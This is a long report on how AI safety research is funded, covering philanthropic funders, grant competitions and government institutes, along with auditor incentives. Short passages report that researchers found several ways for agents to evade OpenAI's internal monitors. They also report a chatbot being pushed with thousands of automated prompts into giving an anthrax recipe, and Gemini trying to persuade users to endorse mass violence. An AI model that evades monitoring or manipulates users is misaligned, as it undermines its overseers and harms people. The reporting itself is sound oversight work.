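| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund based in the UK | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Grant rounds for the donor Jaan Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | Pooled grant rounds, new in 2026 | 0 | 45 |
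| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 20 |
| Four smaller funders | BlueDot Impact, GTR, Manifund, Transformative AI Fund | 7 | 33 |
| Total | | 566 | 1,852 |

Manifund warns that many of these numbers are best guesses based on public information and that some money appears in two rows. Coefficient, for example, gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes small grants of its own. The rows also cover much more than research. In 2025 the SFF funded a centre for AI journalism, a forecasting website and a biotechnology company alongside alignment researchers.

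Coefficient's figures are close to Manifund's. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Manifund reached $409 million by adding two Coefficient funds, one for AI and one for catastrophic risks more broadly. Coefficient expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

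That $1 billion may include some biosecurity funding. Coefficient Giving's description of the team that makes these grants puts the 2026 total for AI and biosecurity together at about $1 billion. Biosecurity had already received more than $150 million by September, which would leave at most about $850 million for AI. But Muehlhauser (2026), writing from inside Coefficient in *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, also expected about $1 billion for AI, from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation alone.

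A funding commitment may cover several years. Coefficient has approved $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI. Counting the whole sum towards 2026 adds $68 million to that year's total, although Epoch will spend only about $23 million a year. Researchers outside the labs will therefore have less than $1 billion to spend this year, and some already have money for 2027 and 2028.

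The figure for the OpenAI Foundation is much less certain. Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", a programme that covers model safety, engineered pandemics, cyberattacks and effects on young people. An equal split among these four areas would leave about $33 million for model safety. Manifund found no published list of grantees by November, five months later. Longview's $200 million figure comes from hiring materials that it has since taken down.

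### What it means to depend on one funder

Coefficient supplied 72% of the 2025 total, or 69% if its own figure of $351 million replaces Manifund's. Its share is expected to fall to 54% in 2026 because the other funders are growing faster. By the Herfindahl index, which economists used to measure how unevenly farm grants fell across states, funding in 2025 was as concentrated as if fewer than two equal-sized funders had supplied it. For 2026 the equivalent number is about three.

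If Coefficient had given a quarter less in 2025, the other funders on the list would have had to raise their giving by 65% to fill the gap. In 2026 they would need to raise it by 29%, which would still be difficult at short notice.

The other funders are also less independent of Coefficient than the table suggests. Moskovitz is providing $29 million of the $63 million that the SFF recommended in its main 2026 round, and Manifund lists him among the donors to Lightcone Commons. An organisation that replaces part of its Coefficient grant with an SFF grant may still rely on Moskovitz's money.

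So far this dependence has not hurt the field, since Coefficient roughly doubled its commitments to AI safety in one year, nearly tripled them in the next, and renews grants generously. The danger is that Coefficient could change its priorities or have less money to give, and grantees would have no claim to further funding. Hatch funds lost about 2.5% of their value a year, which recipients could plan around, whereas a foundation can decline to renew a grant that pays for most of an institute.

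Coefficient attributes its recent growth partly to its belief that transformative AI (AI that changes society on the scale of an industrial revolution) may arrive within a few years. One of its teams plans only for that case, while the others plan for a range of arrival dates. If Coefficient became certain that transformative AI would arrive early, it would have little reason to pay for research that needs ten years, and no other funder is large enough to replace it.

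Grantees know about the risk. When a commenter asked why groups that Coefficient admired still lacked money, Muehlhauser replied that some were trying to diversify and that money from other sources was scarcer. Coefficient has also started to bring in other donors. In 2025 it more than doubled the money it directed from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

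### The Alignment Project

The clearest example of an open competition is the Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute launched in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, companies and charities. The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, at most 7.5% of applications (AI Security Institute, *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*).

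*The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, from the AI Security Institute, required applicants in the first stage to describe the problem in up to 500 words, the planned results and timetable in up to 500, and the budget in up to 200. Shortlisted applicants then spent four weeks improving a full proposal with a "research sponsor", an expert whom the institute assigned to them. A panel that did not include the sponsors assessed the proposals. Each funder in the coalition could score applications by its own criteria.

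This two-stage design saved applicants a lot of work because the first stage eliminated 87% of them. If a short application takes a quarter as long as a full one, the 800 short applications and 101 full ones took as much work as 301 full ones, compared with 800 full ones in a single-stage competition.

The first stage was the most selective, even though reviewers had the least information then. It kept one application in eight, and the institute planned to tell applicants the result a week after the deadline. At the second stage, the panel could fund 59% of the proposals. Since reviewers struggle to rank good proposals, the quick first stage probably rejected some that were as good as those it kept.

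Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000. The original £15 million would have paid for only about 33 projects of average size, but lab money helped raise the total to £27 million by February, when the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) announced the awards. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of that total. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also contribute, but the coalition has not published their shares.

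The institute pays grantees monthly in arrears, once they have reported on agreed milestones. A nonprofit with £450,000 over 18 months would have to find £25,000 for the first month's work before any money arrived. Universities can easily cover that, but a new research group may not have the money. The institute may make one advance payment in exceptional cases.

In February both the AI Security Institute and the government promised a second round for the summer of 2026. By August the institute had closed applications and said it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants (*The Alignment Project*). More than 700 teams had applied unsuccessfully in the first round, and those hoping to submit improved proposals had no second round to enter. Someone deciding whether to leave a secure job for alignment research can't rely on a competition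 that may run only once.

### The labs' own fund

At first, the AI Safety Fund kept the choice of grantees more separate from the labs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, set up the fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million from those companies, three foundations and Jaan Tallinn. The Meridian Institute, an outside nonprofit, ran it. For the first round in 2024, the fund approached researchers directly and asked them to work on ways to test models for dangerous abilities, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*.

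It paid only for research on model versions that companies had already released. That rule suited evaluation research, but it excluded most theoretical alignment work and any research on models that did not yet exist.

In late 2024 the AI Safety Fund issued open calls on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum took over the fund itself (Frontier Model Forum, *AI Safety Fund*). In December 2025 the fund announced grants totaling more than $5 million to 11 of over 100 applicants, including university teams and independent evaluators such as Apollo Research and SecureBio (Frontier Model Forum, *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*).

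Nothing in that list suggests that the labs avoided awkward topics, and one grant pays Apollo to build monitors that can catch AI agents scheming against their users. But only the outside administrator separated the companies from the decisions, and when it closed, the companies' own association replaced it. A fund with its own endowment and trustees would have survived losing its administrator.

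The fund is also small. Its total is about a seventh of the grant that Coefficient recently recommended for Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory. The forum plans to spend what remains on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks. Manifund found no new grants from the fund in 2026 and thinks it is winding down.

Labs and their suppliers also give computing. Thinking Machines Lab offers up to $50,000 of credits on Tinker, its service for adapting models, for safety research on models whose weights anyone can download (Thinking Machines Lab, *Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). The chipmaker Nvidia has promised British researchers $250 million worth of computing over five years, a long commitment for this field, to study the safety of AI agents (*Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety*, a 2026 report in The News International). A team that lacks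 money for staff can't make much use of computing, however.

### Federal grants in the United States

The main current federal programme is AI Forge, run jointly by DARPA, the US military's research arm, and the National Science Foundation. It funds university research on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control, robustness and assurance. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, also takes part. Abstracts for the second cycle were due on 6 November 2026. Awards are about $1.5 million over one year, which is generous for a university team but leaves very little time to hire and train one.

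In December 2025 Representative Kevin Kiley introduced a bill that would have the National Academy of Sciences write guiding principles for AI research and design a broader grant programme for AI safety. The bill has made no progress since, according to congress.wiki. If it passed, the academy would have a year to send Congress a proposal and a budget, and researchers would get money only if Congress then appropriated it.

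None of the funders or programmes described here divides money among safety institutions by a fixed rule. Core university funding is the nearest thing to formula money. A computer science department can use it to create a permanent post in alignment without asking any AI safety funder, though the department has no particular reason to choose alignment over robotics.

### Invited grants

Most of Coefficient's money goes to people its staff already know or have sought out. Its grantmakers look for gaps in the field, find someone who could lead an organisation to fill one, and help that person start it. Muehlhauser says his colleagues closed one open call to make time for this work, because many gaps had attracted no good applications.

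Coefficient approves grants quickly. A typical grant now needs approval from one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient approved $10 million for an institute, led by the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman, to draw mathematicians into AI safety. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, was several times the size of the whole Alignment Project.

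Invited grants can draw on the kind of knowledge that a station director has and a panel lacks, and they spare applicants most of the work of competing. But two people decide instead of a panel, and researchers whom the grantmakers don't know may never be considered. Coefficient does invite strangers to propose new organisations through Project Tailwind, which offers from $200,000 to more than $200 million. It automatically rejects proposals that seem to be AI-generated.

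Staff time limits how much Coefficient can grant. A new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and Muehlhauser says that when Coefficient hires one fewer, that money usually goes unspent for another year. He adds that Coefficient can't reconsider every grantee's needs every few months, so a strong group may wait for an increase because nobody has had time to look at its request. An institute funded by formula would not have to wait for staff to review a request.

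Sceptics doubt that staff time is the obstacle. One commenter, who has sometimes evaluated grants for the SFF, named five organisations that could each use another $10 million. The commenter also pointed out that the SFF distributes millions with temporary evaluators who work for a month or two, and suggested that Coefficient could do the same if that works. Muehlhauser answered that the SFF only responds to applications, which takes much less time than creating organisations, and that some extra spending at good groups would fall below Coefficient's standard. Nobody has compared the results of the two methods.

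### General support

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gives nearly all its grants, including small ones to individual researchers, as general support, the funders' name for core funding. In 2025 it recommended $34.3 million across 88 grants, an average of about $390,000 (*SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025).

Twelve evaluators, whom the SFF calls recommenders, each estimate how much good another dollar would do at each applicant, at every level of funding. The donor states how much to trust each recommender. Software then combines the estimates into suggested grants, which the donor can adjust. In 2025 the recommenders worked in three groups, which often backed different organisations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit long known for alignment theory, received $46,000 through one group and $1.56 million through another. Part of such a gap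 may be tactical, since a recommender has less reason to fund an organisation that someone else is already funding. Even so, an applicant's grant can depend heavily on who evaluates it that year.

About $9.7 million, or 28%, of the SFF's 2025 total was in matching pledges, which the fund pays only if other donors contribute. The evaluation nonprofit METR could receive $548,000, but $428,000 of that depended on matching. To collect the full match, METR would have to raise $428,000 elsewhere if the SFF gave one dollar for each outside dollar, or about $143,000 if it gave three.

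Matching pushes organisations to find other donors and reduces their dependence on any one of them. States must also match the Hatch funds they receive, but they can raise their share through taxes, while a small nonprofit has to persuade donors to give.

The SFF's total rose from $33 million in 2023 to $41 million, fell to $35 million, then rose to $64 million. Its main round in 2026 came to more than twice the top of its own estimate. Even increases like this are hard for grantees to plan around. The SFF can also withdraw a recommendation after announcing it, as it did in October 2026 over a researcher's public statements.

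Coefficient also gives general support, including the $25.6 million grant to BlueDot. Larger research nonprofits combine money from several funders. For example, FAR.AI, a safety research institute, secured more than $30 million in commitments during 2025 from funders including Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the SFF and the AI Safety Fund (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*).

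### Regranting

Newcomers are most likely to get their first money through regranting. The SFF gives about 40 people, called Speculators, roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each to approve fast grants. Their combined budget is about $20 million, up from $4 million when the programme began. A Speculator grant also guarantees the applicant a place in the next main round (Survival and Flourishing Fund), and more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one. So a researcher usually has to convince one Speculator before the full set of recommenders will consider the application.

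On Manifund, individual regrantors make their own funding decisions, sometimes within days. The platform moved about $7 million to roughly 167 projects in the first ten months of 2026, an average of about $42,000 each. BlueDot's Rapid Grants average about $3,000, with applications that take about 15 minutes and decisions that take five days on average.

FAR.AI has redistributed a $12 million grant from Open Philanthropy among academics and independent researchers. It considers only people nominated by experts with a strong record, because it lacks the capacity to evaluate more candidates (FAR.AI's *Grantmaking*). Regranting does not solve the shortage of evaluators if the intermediary also has too few.

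Intermediaries can also fail. The Long-Term Future Fund made 100 to 200 small grants a year until 2024, but only 20 in 2025, and it closed in August 2026. Its managers attributed the closure partly to institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and policy work. The Transformative AI Fund replaced it, but had published none of its grants by November.

### Sizes, lengths and odds

The terms that funders publish are below. Manifund, which collected most of them, gives no length for many programmes.

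| Kind of money | Programme | Size of grant | Length | Applicants funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open competition | Alignment Project | £50,000 to £1 million | Varies | 7.5% |
| Open competition | AI Safety Fund, 2025 awards | Over $450,000 on average | No figure | Under 11% |
| Open competition | grantmaking.ai, 2026 | $30,000 on average | No figure | 5.7% |
| Open competition | Schmidt Sciences and Google DeepMind's joint call on multi-agent safety | Up to $1 million | 1 to 2 years | No result yet |
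| Open competition | AI Forge | About $1.5 million | 1 year | No figure |
| Invited grant | Coefficient to Redwood Research | Over $70 million | 2 years | No open call |
| Invited grant | Coefficient to Epoch AI | $68 million | 3 years | No open call |
| General support | SFF, 2025 | $390,000 on average | No figure | No figure |
| General support | Coefficient to BlueDot | $25.6 million | 3 years | No open call |
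| Regranting | Manifund, 2026 | $42,000 on average | No figure | No figure |

Competitions for AI safety funding are harder to win than most that researchers have studied. The UK research councils in Pollitt and colleagues' survey funded 23% of applications, and the National Research Initiative, at its most selective, funded about 5%. In Manifund's grantmaking.ai round, reviewers endorsed 91 of the 581 proposals, but the $1 million budget covered only 33, about 6% of those submitted. A funder could have chosen among the 91 by lottery and saved the effort of ranking them.

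None of these grants runs for more than three years, so even the most generous funder of AI safety gives its grantees no more certainty about the fourth year than NIH would. Redwood received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025 and was promised over $70 million less than a year later, which must make planning easier. But a researcher considering a ten-year problem has to trust that the funder will keep renewing the grants.

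Some donors have promised money for longer than any grant lasts. The German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years to the GTR AI Safety Fund, which supports individuals and new organisations. This makes the fund more durable, but grantees benefit only if it makes long-term commitments to them in turn, and it has not published how long its grants last.

### Money from the labs' founders and staff

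Much more money may come from people who own shares in the labs. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). If donors spent 10% of that a year, they would give away about $37 billion. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that the company's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

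*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) describes $40 billion a year as Coefficient's next wave of money, but Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, was talking about all the new giving. He told Smith that Coefficient had "basically no idea" how much it would receive. Global health, animal welfare and many other causes will compete for the same donors. Just 1% of the $37 billion would give AI safety another $370 million a year, nearly as much as Coefficient gave it in 2025.

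This money would make the field less dependent on one fortune but more dependent on the share prices of two companies. The OpenAI Foundation's assets already depend on OpenAI's value. If investors lost faith in AI, both sets of donors would have less to give at the same time, and the labs might also cut their own safety staff.

Evaluators would also have a conflict of interest, because they would be testing the models that made their donors rich. A test that delayed a product could lower the value of a donor's remaining shares. A donor who sold the shares or gave them away before choosing grantees would remove most of that conflict. Similarly, when Coefficient invests in AI companies, it donates the equity to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, so that its policy funding does not depend on the companies' success.

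Astralis goes further and refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. If the listings succeed, that rule will cut it off from what may be the field's largest new source of money.

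## Case reports from institutes and evaluators outside the labs

A safety institute needs money and AI models to study, and only the companies that build the newest models can offer early access to them. A British government institute, its American counterpart, the nonprofit evaluator METR, and standing groups funded by short contracts have all had to secure both money and models.

These cases are useful for finding out what each body depends on and what happened when somebody changed it, but they can't show which funding terms produce better research. The bodies differ in country, size and legal position as well as in how they get their money. All of them are still operating, so the comparison leaves out groups that ran out of money and closed.

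| Body | Who pays | For how long | Who sets the agenda | What could end the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | British taxpayers, through a government department | A four-year plan, to March 2030 | Ministers and the institute's leaders | New ministers, or labs that refuse access |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Congress, through the Commerce Department | A year at a time | The commerce secretary and the White House | A budget cut or a change of administration |
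| METR | Charitable donors | The length of each grant | Its own staff, within the access that labs allow | Donors who leave, or labs that refuse access |
| Groups preparing tests for the EU | In the cases below, a charitable fund | About six months | A regulator's deadline | The end of the contract |

### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government founded the institute in November 2023 to test advanced AI models and study their risks. It was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until this July. DSIT (2026) reported that by the end of March 2026 the institute had more than 100 technical staff and had tested over 30 models. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, 2026) describes a test in which staff sent a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it gave them a recipe for making anthrax at home.

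The institute's budget is set further ahead than that of any grant-funded safety group. DSIT's research plans allot it £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years. Campaign for Science and Engineering's *Analysis of DSIT R&D budget allocations* (2025) welcomed these plans, the first since 2022 to cover several years, because they let people plan ahead. But the plans also cut the institute's budget by 9% and then freeze it. If prices rise by 2% a year, the last £60 million will buy about 6% less than the first.

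In October 2026 the government more than reversed the cut. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute's testing, research and work on technical standards. HM Treasury did not say how many years the money covers. If spread over the four-year plan, it would raise the average budget by half, to £90 million a year.

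The institute is still small beside the companies it tests. Anthropic's operating expenses last year exceeded $12 billion, according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026), so £60 million would cover less than two and a half days of those expenses. Private donors can also give as much as the government. The extra £120 million is about the same as Coefficient's grant to Resolution, whose leader was previously the institute's chief scientist.

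On 22 July, less than four months into DSIT's four-year plan, the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The Institute for Government, a think tank, had considered DSIT a rare example of a well-planned department. In Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*, one peer estimated that such reorganisations take a year, long enough for three generations of AI models. So far the move seems to have brought the institute closer to the centre of government, and its extra money came three months later.

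Political support for the institute has swung widely within a year. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) described support as weakening under the previous prime minister. Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs give away part of their wealth, was worried enough to give a British think tank $100,000 for polling and press work to defend the country's safety bodies. By 30 November, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham was offering the institute's expertise to AI companies and other governments. A director who had planned in the spring for a smaller institute would have been wrong by the autumn, and support could fall again under the next prime minister.

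Ministers also influence what the institute studies. In February 2025 the minister then responsible renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected its focus on risks such as chemical weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud. The institute continued to support alignment research, launching the Alignment Project five months later, but researchers starting on a ten-year theoretical problem could not have been sure in February that it would.

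### What the British budget cannot buy

The AI Security Institute lists early access to leading models among its main assets, alongside priority use of more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing. The British state owns the computing, but the institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, so its early access depends on the goodwill of a few mostly American companies.

In September 2026 that goodwill gave way to pressure from Washington. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reported that the White House wanted American agencies to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British saw them. Anthropic declined to submit a model for the second time in a month, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*. The White House then dropped the request,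 according to a British newspaper cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, report that the interruption lasted 17 days and conclude that the institute can no longer take its access for granted. Seventeen days is short, but labs now release models every few weeks or months, and test results that arrive after a release can't affect it. The institute's budget did not change during the interruption, and a larger one would not have helped, so even fully secure core funding would not remove this weakness.

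British critics therefore want a law. In July the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, called for a regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). In a June debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a peer complained that the government's AI Security Institute had found ways around the safeguards of two Anthropic models and that Anthropic had released one anyway. The peer did not say whether Anthropic fixed the flaws first, and the institute could only advise in any case. In August the AI minister still defended voluntary testing but would not rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

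Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it couldn't stop an American president from forbidding companies to share models early. A legal requirement might also lead companies to volunteer less. The institute says it now gets privileged insight into how they develop models, and a company forced to hand over a model could still refuse to explain how it made it.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute rely less on early access to models. They propose that it develop shared testing tools, help British testing firms become trusted suppliers, and study neglected subjects such as how to verify what an AI agent has done. They also warn that making it a research funder would stretch its technical staff, although it already runs the Alignment Project. Under their plan, labs would have less power to block the institute's work, since most of it wouldn't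 need their permission. But someone else would have to judge whether a new model is safe to release, which only early testing can determine.

### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The American and British institutes began at the same time, and the American one dropped "safety" from its name soon after the British one did. The Commerce Department created it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the federal agency that sets measurement standards. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department announced that CAISI would agree voluntary standards with companies, test American and foreign AI for security risks, and oppose foreign rules that burden American firms. The department did not need a vote in Congress to create the institute, rename it or assign it these tasks.

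Congress funds the centre through annual votes on the standards agency's budget. For fiscal 2024 it allowed up to $10 million to set the centre up, about an eighth of what Britain now plans to spend on its own institute each year. The centre's funding is less certain than a Hatch station's because no formula sets it and the centre's only clients are a few companies and the security agencies.

Its duties have meanwhile grown. On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered the government to test frontier models for hacking abilities before release, with companies giving agencies up to 30 days of early access. Founders Pledge, which supports such testing, describes the American, British and European bodies as small teams that need outside help even for basic work. The White House finished its framework for the tests in August but had not published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House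 framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Until the White House publishes it, outsiders can't tell how demanding the tests are or which results would delay a model's release.

CAISI has a much smaller recorded budget than its British counterpart, but it belongs to the government that the labs most want to please. A White House request was enough to make companies hold models back from Britain. The same influence can get CAISI access to models for as long as the White House wants them tested, but a president who lost interest could stop the tests without cutting CAISI's budget. Its researchers would therefore find it hard to promise a ten-year alignment programme, however much money Congress appropriated.

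### METR

Donors fund METR, which has no government backing. In 2024 the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropists assembled by the organisers of the TED conferences, awarded it about $17 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund offered it much less in 2025. In its reports up to 2025, METR stated that it had accepted no payment from AI companies for evaluating their models, although they had given it free access and computing credits.

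Under this rule, a lab that dislikes METR's findings can't cut METR's income. But the lab can refuse METR access next time, which may be nearly as bad for an evaluator. METR's staff choose what they would like to examine, but each lab decides how much of it they see.

On 20 October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning goals that conflict with what people intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. But it called the company's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

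*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* was published two days later. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, had spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid detection. They also found that, when the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. This is good evidence that outsiders with enough access can find problems that a well-funded lab has missed.

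On 5 November METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Using internal company data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

The redaction may have been justified, but it means readers must take METR's word for the estimate. That makes METR's independence more important, and the rule against payment is a large part of the reason to trust that independence. Criticism had not ended METR's access by then, since a new review using Anthropic's data appeared 16 days after the October one. But Anthropic had probably agreed to that work before it read the criticism, so a better test will be whether the invitations continue in 2027.

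METR's donors are funding independent reviews for some of the richest companies in the world. That is a reasonable use of charity while nobody else will pay for them. It becomes harder to justify if every lab wants a review for every major model, because the reviews would then take up the time of people who could be developing better evaluation methods.

### Groups on short contracts

Some evaluators work to a regulator's timetable. On 2 August 2026 the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, gained the power to enforce the EU's rules on the most capable models. Those rules cover the risk that a model will manipulate people, and Founders Pledge judged that the office lacked the capacity to test for it. So Founders Pledge paid two nonprofits in the first half of 2026 to prepare tests.

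FAR.AI received $500,000 to develop manipulation tests for a group of organisations working with the office. FAR.AI had already found that Google's Gemini would try to talk users into endorsing mass violence even though it refused the same request when they made it directly. Google then built its own tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those subjects by more than 50 percentage points. Apart Research received $200,000 for a six-month task force to produce measurements that the office could act on.

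If one researcher costs $150,000 a year including overheads, $200,000 pays for fewer than three people for six months. That may be enough to adapt existing methods to a known risk, but it is too little to investigate whether those methods measure the right thing, and six months is too short to attract someone from a secure job. The deadline largely determines the agenda, because a late test is less useful to the regulator even if it is better.

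Tham's study of biomedical laboratories suggests that a short contract does less harm to a group that has other money. FAR.AI has several larger grants, so when its $500,000 contract runs out, the people who built the tests can probably stay and improve them. At a group without other funding, they would have to find another contract at once, and the group would lose much of what they had learned.

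The tests need upkeep, because a test written for the models of early 2026 will miss new ways of manipulating people. Founders Pledge funded something closer to maintenance when it gave $63,000 to the EvalEval Coalition, a group of about 400 people who wrote a common format for recording test results. CAISI has adopted the format. The grant pays for a public dashboard of results, which somebody will have to keep current after the money is spent.

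Founders Pledge made these grants quickly, and without them the office might have started enforcement with no usable tests of manipulation. This is still an odd arrangement for a regulator, because a donor outside the EU's political system chose which of the office's gaps to fill, and the office can't require that donor to pay again next year.

### When the tested company pays

Companies may soon become the main customers for outside evaluation. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027, so the companies and their auditors will have to agree on what the first audits cover before there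 is a common standard.

There is a respectable case for having the labs pay for outside evaluation. They create the risk, so it is fairer for them to pay to check it than for taxpayers or charities to do so. They can also afford it, since 1% of Anthropic's operating expenses last year would have been $120 million, more than the British institute's annual budget. They benefit too, as OpenAI and Google did when outsiders found faults that the companies' own staff could then fix. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei went further and proposed laws that would require outside testing and place evaluators inside the labs.

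Suppose a nonprofit evaluator receives $10 million a year in grants and then takes on two audits at $3 million each. Its income rises to $16 million, of which 37.5% comes from the companies it tests. If the audits cost 90% of the fees, they leave $600,000 for research of its own choosing. But if donors notice the new income and cut their grants by just 6%, that money disappears, and the organisation could end up larger and busier with no more money for long-horizon research than before.

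The income may also be less secure than it looks. Audits recur every year, as formula funds do, but only six buyers have been announced, and each can change its auditor. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite a government estimate that AI assurance, the business of checking AI systems, could be worth nearly £20 billion a year to Britain by 2030, up from a little over £1 billion now. But most of that would come from checking ordinary uses of AI, such as hiring or lending software, and firms that do this well may know little about whether a frontier model hides its abilities.

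The conflict of interest comes mainly from contract renewal. In the example, suppose a severe report raises the chance of losing a client from 10% to 40%. The auditor's expected loss is 30% of $3 million, or $900,000 of the next year's income, which is several people's salaries. This can affect the result even if no one lies. An auditor can test the dangers the client suggests, accept a narrower set of documents, or describe a serious fault as an area for improvement. A company that chooses its own auditor can also interview several and hire the one whose methods worry it least.

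Good evidence from another field suggests that this problem is real and that changing the terms of payment reduces it. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan report a two-year experiment with pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others recheck some readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

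The experiment changed several things together, so it doesn't show whether the random assignment, the central payment or the rechecking mattered most. Rechecking a factory is simpler than rechecking an AI lab, because a second inspector can put a probe in the same chimney. An auditor's opinion of a lab's monitoring depends on interviews, internal records and judgement, so two honest auditors could disagree. That makes a biased opinion harder to detect, which strengthens the case for not letting labs choose their own auditors.

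The White House timetable, as announced, leaves companies to hire their own auditors. If METR keeps its rule against accepting fees, firms with less experience and fewer scruples may do the audits. If it accepts them, its criticism of a client will carry less weight with readers who cannot see the evidence. Payment through a common fund would avoid this dilemma, although the companies that supply the fund may still try to steer it, as levy payers in Australian farming steered research towards quick results.

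## Funding designs compared on the same budget

AI safety has no formula funding to study, so a funder choosing a design has to rely partly on evidence from farm research and partly on arithmetic. Some of that evidence depends on features that AI safety lacks.

### What carries over from agriculture

Slow foundational work matters in both agricultural research and AI safety. Huffman and colleagues list soil-conserving tillage and hybrid corn among the research that took decades and then brought very high returns, and alignment theory could follow the same course. Both fields also produce results that help people who never paid for them, and both have a rich industry that will fund whatever research it can sell. The farm economists' arguments about spillovers and about protecting slow work from short grants depend only on these features, so they should hold for AI safety too.

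The formula itself is harder to transfer, because safety research has no equivalent of farm population to base it on. A funder could allocate the money by some other number, such as each institution's research staff, but the institutions would control that number, whereas experiment stations can't change the census.

AI safety also has no counterpart to farm productivity, so if a formula sent money to the wrong places, no figure would reveal it.

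American agriculture added competition to a system that already had buildings, staff and local supporters. In 1990, thirteen years after Congress authorised competitive grants, all but 11 state stations still received more than 90% of their money from USDA's research office through formulas. AI safety would have to do the reverse, adding steady money to a field that depends on competitions and invited grants. Someone would first have to decide which institutions deserve it, and that decision would itself be a competition for a larger award than any project grant.

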